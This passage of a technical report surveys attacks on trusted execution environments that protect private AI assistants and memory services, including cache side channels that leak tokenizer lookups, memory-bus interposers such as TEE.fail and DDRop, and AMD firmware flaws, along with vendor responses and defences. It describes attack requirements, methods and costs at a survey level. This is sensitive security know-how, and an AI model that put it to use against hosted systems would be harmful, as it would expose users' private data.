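The model's answers may be exposed too. After the model produces token numbers, software looks them up in another table to turn them back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expect this step to leak in a similar way, but didn't test this.

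### The vendors' position

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues reported their findings to Intel and to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which all publicly rely on this kind of hardware for private AI. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement from April, describes the attack as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware. In Intel's view, developers can prevent it by following Intel's side-channel advice in the software they run inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a bulletin from May, takes the same position on AMD's processors, which the researchers hadn't attacked. AMD considers the techniques "already known, documented, and out-of-scope" and sees no new vulnerability in its products.

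There is a reasonable case for this position, since nobody broke the encryption and sharing caches helps make processors fast. A program's developers, unlike the chip, can also identify which of its lookups depend on a secret. Cryptographers have long written code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key, and a tokenizer written that way wouldn't leak through this channel.

But the advice suits short secrets much better than whole texts. Intel refers developers to *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019), which predates today's AI assistants. Intel's guidance lists API keys, passwords and cryptographic keys as the secrets attackers most often seek. These are short, and a few carefully written routines can handle them. With a private assistant, the whole text is secret, and every program that processes it would need the same care. Commonly used tokenizers weren't written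 to resist side-channel attacks.

Some of the leakage also comes from the design of TDX, which includes functions that let the host manage the protected machine's memory. The host needs these functions for tasks such as moving a running machine to another server. According to Hornetz and colleagues, many protected machines never need them, but their owners cannot switch them off.

The vendors do act on some side channels. Intel added protection against single-stepping, in which the host runs a protected machine one instruction at a time to observe it more closely. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) bypassed that protection, and Intel announced that it would fix the problem. *SKYFALL*, a paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attack that extracts data from a protected machine through the processor's cache, and AMD assigned the flaw an official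 vulnerability number. AMD thus treats leaked data as a flaw but leaves developers to deal with leaks of the data's location in memory. That distinction matters little for a tokenizer, because an attacker can reconstruct the text from the memory locations the tokenizer accesses.

The exclusion removes a large part of what a TEE is supposed to provide for users who distrust the host, because the host is the attacker in this attack. Hornetz and colleagues say on their website that the attack applies to anyone who processes sensitive prompts in TDX on a host that might be malicious or compromised.

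TDX still makes spying harder. The host of an ordinary virtual machine can copy its entire memory at any time. With TDX, the host has to install special software and observe each prompt as it comes in, so it can't later recover prompts it didn't observe. TDX therefore protects well against a stolen disk or an employee who looks through stored files, but poorly against a cloud company that decides to spy on a customer or is forced to by a government.

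Remote attestation can confirm that the machine runs a tokenizer that hides its lookups, but not whether the host is observing.

### Hiding the lookups

One low-overhead defense is to arrange the table in a secret random order. Hornetz and colleagues consider this incomplete because other attacks may not need to know the order in advance. Lee and colleagues argue that it gives no real protection, since a host that can send test prompts can find out where the entries are.

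A stronger defence is to make the lookups oblivious. Hornetz and colleagues put the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary in an existing oblivious data structure and looked up 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as with an ordinary table, depending on how much space each entry got. Each token still took only microseconds, and they judged the slowdown acceptable for short prompts because the model itself takes far longer. They ran this test on a desktop processor and timed only the lookups.

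Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this approach on a complete system and viewed it less favourably. Even a tuned version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer, or 5.1 times in the worst case. One reason is that a tokenizer does many lookups for every token it produces, about 15 with Llama 3.1.

Their own system, OTRO, appeared in June 2026 and uses an older kind of oblivious RAM. It keeps the table in a secret random order and stores recently fetched entries in a buffer, which it scans from end to end at every lookup. If the entry is already in the buffer, OTRO reads a dummy entry from the table instead. The host therefore sees one read from a new, random-looking place each time, whether or not the word has come up before.

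The dummies eventually run out, and the software then has to reshuffle the entire table, which is slow. With Llama 3.1, OTRO reshuffles after 16,000 lookups, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Because a tokenizer only reads its table, OTRO can keep several copies in different random orders and reshuffle the used ones in the background while the tokenizer uses the others. Three of the four models tested needed between 26 and 40 copies. OTRO also cuts long prompts into chunks so the graphics chip can start on the first chunk while the tokenizer handles the next.

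Lee and colleagues tested OTRO inside Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. With prompts of 2,000 words, the first word of the answer took about twice as long to arrive as with an unprotected tokenizer, but still only around a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2–4% faster than the unprotected system. The gain comes from the chunking, which the unprotected system didn't use, so it doesn't show that the protection adds no delay. The copies take up 1.2–2.4 gigabytes of extra memory, which is little for a server that runs large models.

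The fourth model, the small Gemma 3 4B, was an exception. The graphics chip processed its prompts faster than the reshuffling could run, so users still waited 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with long prompts.

OTRO doesn't hide the length of a prompt. To measure how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues considered a host that has a list of 20,000 real prompts and knows that the user sent one of them. Identifying it takes log₂(20,000), or about 14.3, bits of information. The length in bytes provides 8.75 bits on average, which leaves about 5.5, equivalent to a choice among about 46 equally likely prompts. The exact number of lookups would narrow this to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600, which brings the number of prompts back to about 46.

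That test is deliberately harder for OTRO than a real attack, since a real host has no such list. A question combined with a few personal memories is unlikely to be on anybody's list, and its length alone reveals very little about its contents. OTRO closes the channel that TDXRay used, but it does not protect the tokenizer against leaks through the timing of instructions.

### Detecting the host and changing the hardware

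Software inside the protected machine could also try to detect the attack by counting interruptions and cache misses, which TDXRay makes unusually frequent. While the host was locating the table, the model ran about ten times slower than normal, which should be easy to spot. Hornetz and colleagues propose this monitoring but didn't build it, so nobody knows how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. An alarm during a user's prompt might also come too late to protect that prompt.

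The most thorough solution would be to change the processor. The cache currently can't hold both the host's and the protected machine's versions of the same memory address, so one pushes out the other, and the host can detect this. Intel could let the two coexist by labeling each cached item with the identity of its encryption key. It could also make the host's attempts to access protected memory always look the same. Neither change would stop the host from using its memory-management functions to see which larger, 4,096-byte areas of memory the machine uses. To prevent that, TDX would need to let the owner lock those functions.

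All of this is theoretical so far, and the changes to the cache would require new chips. Turning off the cache would make the machine too slow to use and still leave the larger areas visible. On today's hardware, an oblivious tokenizer is the only one of these defences that has been measured.

### Leaks after tokenization

An oblivious tokenizer protects only the tokenization step. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the model itself can leak the text if it runs on the main processor and uses a common shortcut, loading only the weights of the neurons (small computing units) that are active for each token. This saves time, but it makes the choice of weights to load depend on the text.

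Jo and colleagues at Yonsei University tested five models inside Intel TDX. They recovered both prompts and answers almost perfectly by observing just 100 neurons in the first layer. Their scores were above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences and gives 1 for a perfect match. The observation slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%, so it would be much harder to detect than the setup stage of TDXRay. The host also didn't need to send any prompts, so restricting a virtual machine to its owner wouldn't help.

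The attack needs a copy of the model's weights, but it still worked well when the researchers adapted the models in ways the attacker didn't know about. It applies to fewer services than TDXRay because most large services run their models on graphics chips. Some systems split the work between graphics chips and the main processor, which handles the less active neurons. In a test of that setup, the researchers recovered the text perfectly for three models, mostly for a fourth, and hardly at all for the fifth.

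Running the whole model on a protected graphics chip would prevent this leak. Turning off the shortcut would too, but the shortcut can make a model up to twice as fast. A small private memory service that runs its model on ordinary processors to save money has the most reason to use the shortcut, and would have to turn it off to prevent this leak.

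## TEE.fail and DDRop: attacks with a device on the memory bus

TDXRay needed only software. A host that can also open the server can attach a device to the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and the memory modules. The device, called an interposer, is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an interposer, a device placed on the memory bus, could steal the keys Intel machines use to prove that their TEEs are genuine. In September 2026, another group's attack, DDRop, used an interposer to copy a confidential virtual machine's memory in plain text. Both attacks exploit a compromise chipmakers made when they extended memory encryption from small programs to whole servers.

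### What the encryption leaves out

Intel's earlier TEEs on PC processors could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory. Server processors raised this limit to a terabyte, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that the change came with weaker encryption. The newer encryption is deterministic and doesn't check freshness, which means whether the data are the latest written.

Deterministic encryption turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text, or ciphertext, every time. Suppose a memory service uses one fixed address to record whether the user has taken today's lamotrigine. Someone listening on the bus sees only the ciphertext:

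| Day | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 7F2A | 7F2A |
| Tuesday | yes | 7F2A | C31D |
| Wednesday | no | 09BE | 58E0 |
| Thursday | yes | 7F2A | A94B |

With deterministic encryption, the listener can tell that Wednesday was different. If they happen to know that the user took the medicine on Monday, they can also work out whether the user took it on the other three days. In the last column, the encryption mixes in a counter that goes up with every write, so repeated values no longer look alike.

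This works best on data with few possible values. Intel's reply to the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext. A sentence about epilepsy has too many possible wordings for such a dictionary to cover. A complete cryptographic key also has too many possible values, but programs often process a key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. The listener can therefore recover the key and use it to access everything else.

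Without freshness checks, the processor also can't tell an old value from a current one. Suppose the user's doctor raises the dose of lamotrigine from 25 to 50 milligrams, and the memory service tries to overwrite the old number. If a device on the bus discards that write, the encrypted 25 stays in memory. The processor later reads it, decrypts it without an error and treats it as the current dose. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

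MemTrust's hash tree would detect an outdated dose on the host's disk. It doesn't cover the TEE's working memory, which MemTrust relies on the processor to protect.

### TEE.fail: listening to the bus

Researchers published four such attacks within a year. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail and DDRop work on DDR5, which current servers use.

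| Attack | Published | Memory | What the device does | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 |

WireTap broke Intel SGX, a TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM broke both SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

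Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company, used second-hand parts to build cheap equipment for listening to a memory bus. They argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, which made these attacks seem practical only for well-funded laboratories.

They tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. On Intel machines, they extracted the secret key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. With it, they could create their own attestation keys and sign any report. This worked even though the machines had all of Intel's security updates and the highest trust status, "UpToDate". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

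On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature didn't prevent this because it hides ciphertext only from the host's software, not from a device on the memory bus. The attack also worked even though the program was written so that its timing wouldn't reveal the key.

The attack also affects graphics chips. An Nvidia chip with TEE protection signs its own attestation report, but the user relies on the main processor's report to know that the chip belongs to the same protected system. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the main processor's report, they could present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, without breaking the Nvidia chip. They did this with several applications, including a chat interface for a language model, which passed every check while running without any TEE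 protection. Someone who typed in the note about epilepsy would have had no technical way to notice that the protection was missing.

### Why one stolen key affects users of other machines

The user's phone checks that genuine hardware signed the attestation report, but it doesn't normally check which Intel machine signed it. Anyone who has the key from one machine can therefore sign a report containing the right hash while running any software they like on an ordinary computer. The phone accepts the report and sends the note to that computer, where the operator can read it.

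Stealing an attestation key is much more serious than stealing one customer's data, because the key lets a fake machine pass attestation even if the user's real server is untouched in a locked room. The attacker still has to get the user's phone to connect to the fake machine. This is easiest for the company that runs the service, its host, or a participant in a network that sends users to any machine with a valid report. A stolen key alone doesn't harm a user whose phone connects to an honest provider.

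When TEEs share secrets, an attack on one can expose data protected by the others. Secret Network, a blockchain for private computation, gives the same master key to every machine that checks its transactions. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret's test network and obtain the secret from which it derives its keys. MemTrust's proposed method of moving a user's memory between TEEs has a similar weakness, because a forged report could make the old TEE send all of that memory to a fake one.

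Intel can revoke the certificate of a machine it knows is compromised. But a report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, and the theft doesn't change the machine's trust status, so Intel may have no reason to suspect that machine.

### DDRop: making the memory forget

The Battering RAM researchers had expected a more advanced device to work on DDR5, according to SecurityWeek. Several of them then built one with colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google. Battering RAM's technique does not work on DDR5, so DDRop makes the memory module discard selected writes without notifying the processor.

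The $159 covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The team has published its designs, so others wouldn't have to repeat most of that research. DDRop is also easier to hide than TEE.fail, which used bulky laboratory equipment and slowed the memory down. DDRop is compact, runs at the memory's full speed, and takes minutes to install. The rest of the attack happens in software, so one visit to the server is enough. Like TEE.fail, DDRop also requires the attacker to control the host's software.

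On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used discarded writes to corrupt the encrypted records that determine which memory a virtual machine may use. Their own virtual machine could then access memory that TDX should have kept from it. They demonstrated two main consequences.

One attack switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The host could then copy the memory in plain text and restore the original settings. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation report stayed the same. If the machine ran a memory service, the copy could include the text of any user memories it was processing and the keys to the rest of the store.

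The other was to forge an attestation report. The researchers started a virtual machine with code of their choice and overwrote the hash that TDX had recorded for it with the hash of a trusted program. TDX then signed a valid report with the false hash. They didn't need to steal a key for this, but they did need a machine with the device installed, which someone with a stolen key wouldn't need.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers showed the attacks on a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. TDX's optional stronger mode checks whether someone has altered encrypted data. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this mode would block tampering with other customers' machines, but attackers could still forge their own machine's report. A memory service that turns it on therefore protects its running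 servers better, but its users could still connect to a fake one.

DDRop's results for AMD SEV-SNP are more limited. The attack can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data, but the forged report and the switch to debug mode were shown only for TDX.

### Whether physical access counts

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the TEE.fail attack works. Intel maintains its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are outside the threat model. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. AMD had already responded in this way to an earlier physical attack, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

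Memory encryption protects against someone who removes a memory module from a server and reads it elsewhere. Both companies count this physical attack as one it should stop, but they exclude attacks that use a device attached to a running machine. Most of their customers are businesses that rent servers from a cloud company they know, and they worry more about hackers, software faults and other tenants than about a technician attaching such a device. A chip that also protected against the technician would have drawbacks for all of these customers.

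De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing should protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. They list three ways an attacker could get such access. A technician, administrator or contractor could install the device. Someone could plant it in a server, or swap in an altered memory module, before the server reaches the data centre. A government could force the provider to allow access.

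The researchers have the better argument if users are promised that the host can't read their memory, because users can't be expected to know that this promise covers the host's software but not physical attacks by the host. The vendors' position is more reasonable if the promise is that reading the memory takes a deliberate physical intrusion, but then users need to know who could carry one out.

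### Three kinds of host

An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its host software at the same time. How hard that is depends on who runs the server.

Attaching an interposer to the memory bus is very difficult at a large cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An outsider would have to get past all of these, and an insider would probably need accomplices, because the people who handle the hardware don't usually control the software that runs on it. The company itself could arrange access to both, but its business would suffer badly if anybody found out. For most people, the chance that someone will use an interposer to read their AI memory at such a company is very small.

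Compelled access is harder to judge. The same post argues that a government would rather make a legal demand than send a technician, and points out that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which usually come with a gag order. That figure is weak evidence about access to AI memory, since US law allows these letters to be used only for certain records, such as subscriber details, and not for the content of messages. But the general argument is sound, because a government that can give a cloud company orders could have it watch memory accesses from software, as in TDXRay, without anybody opening a server.

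Small providers may also have good physical security. After TEE.fail, Phala (2025), which offers TEE hosting, stated that its customers "remain fully protected" because its servers are in professionally run data centres with video surveillance and tamper-evident hardware. Phala also keeps a list of approved processors. This is the company's own assessment, and its claim that there is "no feasible path" for an attack is too strong when the threat includes insiders. One employee of a small provider may well have both the administrator's password and access to the racks. Renting machines from a separate data centre, as Phala does from the French company OVH, reduces this risk, because the two firms would have to cooperate or one would have to break into the other's part of the system.

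The user also has to know that the server is really in the data centre. A standard TDX report from an OVH data centre looks the same as one from somebody's garage. A business that rents the server has a contract and an invoice as evidence of where it is, but a person who uses that business's memory app doesn't have these documents.

The worst case is an anonymous operator in a decentralised computing network, where people rent out their own machines, usually for cryptocurrency, and the network accepts any machine with a valid attestation report. The operator has the server at home, controls all its software and can take as long as they like. No guard would notice the device, and no company's reputation is at stake. Because vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise, the TEE offers almost no protection here, where the person it should keep out has physical access.

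Adding more operators makes confidentiality worse if each of them holds the same secret. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of being an attacker, independently of the others. With *n* operators, the chance that at least one is an attacker is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 10% for 10 operators and 63% for 100. The opposite holds for checking results, since one honest operator among many can expose a wrong answer. Decentralisation can therefore make a service more reliable while making it less private.

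The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary participants join as trusted machines, and the networks seem to have agreed. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid report to join or added such a requirement afterwards. The author's employer is building a network that anyone with a valid report can join, so it had reason to hope for a different result.

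### Proof of Cloud

One response is to make attestation show where the machine is as well as what code it runs. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls this Proof of Cloud and defines it as cryptographic evidence that the hardware belongs to a known data centre operator. If an attacker extracts a key from a server in a garage, reports signed with that key fail the check because no approved operator has vouched for the server. Proof of Cloud also helps against relayed attestation, in which one machine presents another's evidence as its own.

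There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how much they check. The simplest uses the identifier for the physical machine that comes with every TDX report. Google runs a public registry where anyone can look up whether that identifier belongs to one of its servers. The lookup takes a single web request but works only for Google's machines. Flashbots, a company that develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, has already built it into its software.

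Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, would work for any provider. The provider signs a statement that a particular machine is in its inventory, and the user's software compares the statement with the identifier in the report. Intel has published the specification, but according to the Ritual employee's post, the tools weren't available yet and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

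*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). DCEA uses a second source of evidence, a security module called a TPM, which records the software a machine starts with and signs that record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The user's software can compare the TPM's record with the TEE's report because the two partly cover the same software, and further checks tie both to the same machine.

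In tests on Google's cloud, getting a record from a software TPM took about 0.3 seconds, getting the TDX report took 0.05 seconds and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. This is a small delay if it happens once per connection, and the service can reuse some of the results.

In its stronger form, for customers who rent a whole physical server, DCEA also checks the host's software. A host running software modified to spy on memory accesses would fail this check, which partly protects against attacks such as TDXRay. But the provider has to give customers access to the physical TPM, and of the five large providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google fully supported this with TDX. AMD's processors lack some of the records that DCEA compares, so a system like the MemTrust prototype, which runs on AMD, couldn't use DCEA in its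 current form. The TPM's certificate can also reveal the server's region, which some operators would prefer to keep private.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that includes Phala, Flashbots and Secret Network, takes a less technical approach. Its members keep a list of processors that people have verified are held by a particular provider. The alliance also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but according to the Ritual employee's post, only the human verification was in use. Somebody has to verify each processor separately, which would be slow for a network with thousands of them.

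All these methods bring back the need to trust the data centre provider to keep intruders out, not attack its own machines and maintain an accurate inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could remove an approved server from the building, and it would keep passing checks until its endorsement expired or somebody updated the records. A key stolen inside an approved data centre could cause the same problem. Proof of Cloud also doesn't protect users from a provider that follows a government's order.

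Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer article on the same subject, accepts this. It argues that every TEE in a cloud already depends on the data centre operator, so users are better off if they can at least find out who that is. This is an improvement for a person choosing a memory service, who could insist on a provider with a reputation to lose in a country whose laws they are comfortable with. But it promises less than most descriptions of TEEs, which say the user doesn't have to trust the host at all. It also gives large cloud companies an advantage over small ones, which fits poorly with the aim of making people less dependent on a few big firms.

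### What a hardware fix would take

A counter for each block of memory could solve both problems. Including the counter in the encryption would make repeated values look different, and checking it on every read would let the processor detect an old value. The drawback is that the counters would take up too much memory and add work to every access.

Suppose the processor stores an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value with each 64-byte block. That adds 25%, or roughly 256 gigabytes for a terabyte of protected data. The counters also need protection, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old block together with its old counter. The processor can protect them with a hash tree like MemTrust's and keep the root on the chip. If each hash covers eight entries on the level below, the tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor has to check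 every level for a single read, but it can skip most of them when the relevant hashes are in its cache.

More efficient designs may be possible, and a memory service could apply the full protection only to its keys and permissions. Chuang and colleagues consider large-scale memory encryption with the older guarantees an open research problem. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server processor that checks the freshness of all its memory, and neither promised one in its reply to TEE.fail.

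Some researchers want to build TEEs that resist physical attack without anyone having to trust the chipmaker or the data centre. One approach derives the secret key from tiny irregularities in the silicon, which probing the chip would probably destroy. The project developing this approach has a four-year plan, and a complete processor would take longer.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code that it can normally update after a sale. Servers in data centres today will therefore have this weakness until their owners replace them.

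## Fabricked, Staleus and Mior: attacks by the cloud host's own software

In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published attacks that let a cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, the technology that the MemTrust prototype runs on. AMD can stop these attacks with new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, whereas no patch can fix the weakness behind TEE.fail and DDRop. However, the researchers have kept finding new attacks.

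### How a host can mislead the security processor

An AMD server chip contains a small, separate security processor that sets up and manages confidential virtual machines. When the server starts, this processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it. The chip then uses the table to stop the host from tampering with pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine, such as one running someone's memory service.

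The security processor reaches the memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. According to XCA, the researchers' website on these attacks, two of the host's programs can configure this network: the BIOS, which starts the server, and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines. This does no harm on an ordinary server, where the customer has to trust the host anyway. But SEV-SNP's threat model treats both programs as possible attackers, even though the security processor depends on a network they configure.

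A malicious host can therefore misroute the security processor's data. Start-up finishes without an error, and the server reports that the protection is on even though part of the table is missing. Attestation doesn't expose the problem, because the same security processor signs the attestation report.

### Three attacks between April and November

Before Fabricked, *RMPocalypse* (2025) described an attack on the same start-up step that worked on all three generations of AMD processors with SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). AMD released a fix. Six months later, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a host could still trick the security processor into a false start-up by misrouting its data. The Staleus and Mior attacks followed.

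| | Fabricked | Staleus | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | April 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Affected processors | Zen 5, with fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 too | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
| What the attacker needs | Administrator rights on the host | Control of the hypervisor | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card |
| What the host could do | Read and change memory, forge attestation reports | Read and change memory | Read and change memory, forge attestation reports |
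| AMD's fix | November–December 2025 | November–December 2025 | Security firmware in August 2026, full package planned for December |

Staleus works differently from the other two attacks. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the security processor's data go to the right place, but the host makes the processor use outdated copies. The host can then switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, much as DDRop does on Intel machines.

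The researchers and AMD disagree about how hard this is. AMD's bulletin on Staleus, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, says a practical attack requires precise timing. XCA puts the probability of success at 100%, with no physical access and no particular program running in the victim's machine. Both may be right, but with a 100% success rate, the timing is evidently not much of an obstacle for the host.

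With Mior, the researchers attacked the start-up step again. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on a single Zen 5 chip. In a separate test, the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce attestation reports that described a harmless one. Both tests worked with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, so the Fabricked fix doesn't stop it.

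Mior requires more than the other attacks, since the host must control the BIOS and have a suitable device in the server. That would be a real obstacle for a hacker who had broken into the hypervisor, but a much smaller one for a cloud company, which owns the server, installs the BIOS and often already has graphics cards in the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, probably because nobody has to install an interposer.

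*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), another attack in the same family, made the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. Including RMPocalypse, researchers published five attacks in about 13 months on the way one security processor communicates with the rest of the chip.

### Failures elsewhere in the same processors

Other researchers broke SEV-SNP in work that did not involve this network. CISPA's *StackWarp* (January 2026) described how a malicious host could disrupt a program inside a protected machine when the two shared a processor core. The host could steal keys, skip a password prompt or run its own code with the highest privileges.

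SKYFALL, by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that the processor leaves in its cache when a protected machine fails to start. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had altered to pause at the right moment. The team says a real attacker could use a known technique to reach that moment without altering the machine.

### How long a patch takes to arrive

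To fix a flaw in one of its server chips, AMD sends new firmware to the server makers, which build it into a BIOS update for each of their models. The cloud operator then has to install the update and restart its servers.

The researchers told AMD about Staleus in September 2025. AMD gave server makers the fix for Zen 5 on 26 November and for Zen 4 on 15 December, in the same packages that fixed Fabricked. AMD published its bulletin on Staleus on 9 June 2026, nearly six months after the Zen 4 package. The delay gave server makers and operators time to act before attackers could learn about the flaw.

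An earlier patch gives a rough idea of how long server makers take to pass on AMD's fixes. AMD planned to release a Zen 5 firmware package in April 2025 to fix a flaw that could remove the protection from a confidential virtual machine. *Security Center*, the server maker MiTAC Computing's list of security notices, has an entry for that flaw dated 10 June. If AMD kept to its plan, MiTAC's notice came six to ten weeks after the firmware package.

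No cloud operator appears to have announced when it installed the Staleus fix. If the server maker took six to ten weeks and the operator another month, Zen 4 servers would have become safe from Staleus between late February and late March 2026, about five to seven months after the researchers reported it.

The flaw is older than the report. One of the two chips the researchers tested went on sale in November 2022. If it was vulnerable from the start, as seems likely, a memory stored on such a server since then was exposed for about 40 months. This longer exposure matters only if a host found the flaw before the researchers did, which a user cannot rule out.

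Operators can sometimes shorten the wait for a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the bulletin on StackWarp, lets them install either a small microcode update or a full firmware package. For Zen 4, the microcode came out on 14 July 2025 and the package on 15 December, so an operator who installed the microcode could have had the fix five months earlier. The package reached server makers only a month before the attack became public.

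The timing is worse for Mior because the researchers published the attack in November, before AMD's full package was available. AMD dates its security firmware 12 August 2026. If AMD delivers the full package in December and server makers take as long as they did in the 2025 case, their BIOS updates will appear between January and March 2027. Until then, operators who wait for those updates will be running servers with a publicly known flaw.

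The memory service's operator may also have to install updates and restart machines. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, for three other flaws in Zen 5 processors, Google's customers had to update their operating systems, then stop and restart their virtual machines. A small company that leaves its memory service running for months could miss these steps even if Google does everything right.

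A patch also doesn't undo an earlier theft. If the host copied a store's master key before the patch, it can still decrypt any files it saved from that period. The service can protect new memories by changing its keys and re-encrypting everything, but neither that nor destroying the old keys protects the copies the host already has.

### What a user can check

An attestation report for SEV-SNP includes the version numbers of the chip's firmware as well as the hash of the code. The user's phone can refuse to connect if a number is too low. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, gives the minimum for each generation:

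| Processor | Minimum security firmware version | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 29, plus a marker that the fix is active | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

AMD publishes these numbers but leaves enforcement to the software that checks the report. For a memory app, the developer would normally choose the minimum, and most users would never see it. The developer has a reason to delay raising it, because users whose data are on an unpatched server would lose access to their memory until the operator patched it. If the same company writes the app and runs the service, it effectively decides how outdated its own servers may be. Publishing the minimum would at least let outsiders compare it with AMD's figures.

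The Staleus bulletin doesn't give a minimum version. The same packages fix both flaws, so a developer can use the minimum version numbers for Fabricked instead, though AMD doesn't say that they guarantee protection against Staleus.

Suppose a user's phone accepted a report from a Zen 4 server in March 2026, with the right code hash and security firmware version 27. The report's signature is still valid, but the user now knows that a host could forge the hash on version 27, so the report is no longer good evidence of which code received the note about the epilepsy. A new report with version 28 shows that the server has since been updated, but not what it was running in March or whether the host copied the keys.

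Requiring the newest version wouldn't have helped against flaws that AMD hadn't fixed yet. In July 2026, a fully updated Zen 5 server would have passed a check for Fabricked and still been vulnerable to Mior.

The version number can be unreliable. The chip derives the key that signs its reports from a built-in secret and the firmware version, so old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as if it were new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted that secret from Zen 3 processors using only software. A host with the secret could presumably create the signing key for any version, making the version check nearly useless on those chips.

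*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found a way for a cloud provider to convince a third party that a protected machine was running on secure, up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. It proposed small design changes that would reveal when a machine had moved to a vulnerable server. Without such changes, a phone that checks the firmware version only once may not notice if the memory later moves to an older machine.

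### Are published flaws a good sign?

AMD treats attacks by the host's software as its responsibility, at least when they break the protection directly. It acknowledged Staleus as within its threat model and assigned official vulnerability numbers to Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), Staleus (CVE-2025-54509), StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) and SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671). By contrast, it plans no fixes for physical attacks.

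AMD rated both Fabricked and Staleus "medium", however, with scores of 5.9 and 4.0 out of 10. It scored both as causing a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers used the flaws to read protected memory. For someone's private memories, the loss of confidentiality is the worst harm. An operator who uses these scores to decide what to patch first could easily fix less harmful flaws before protecting a memory service from these two.

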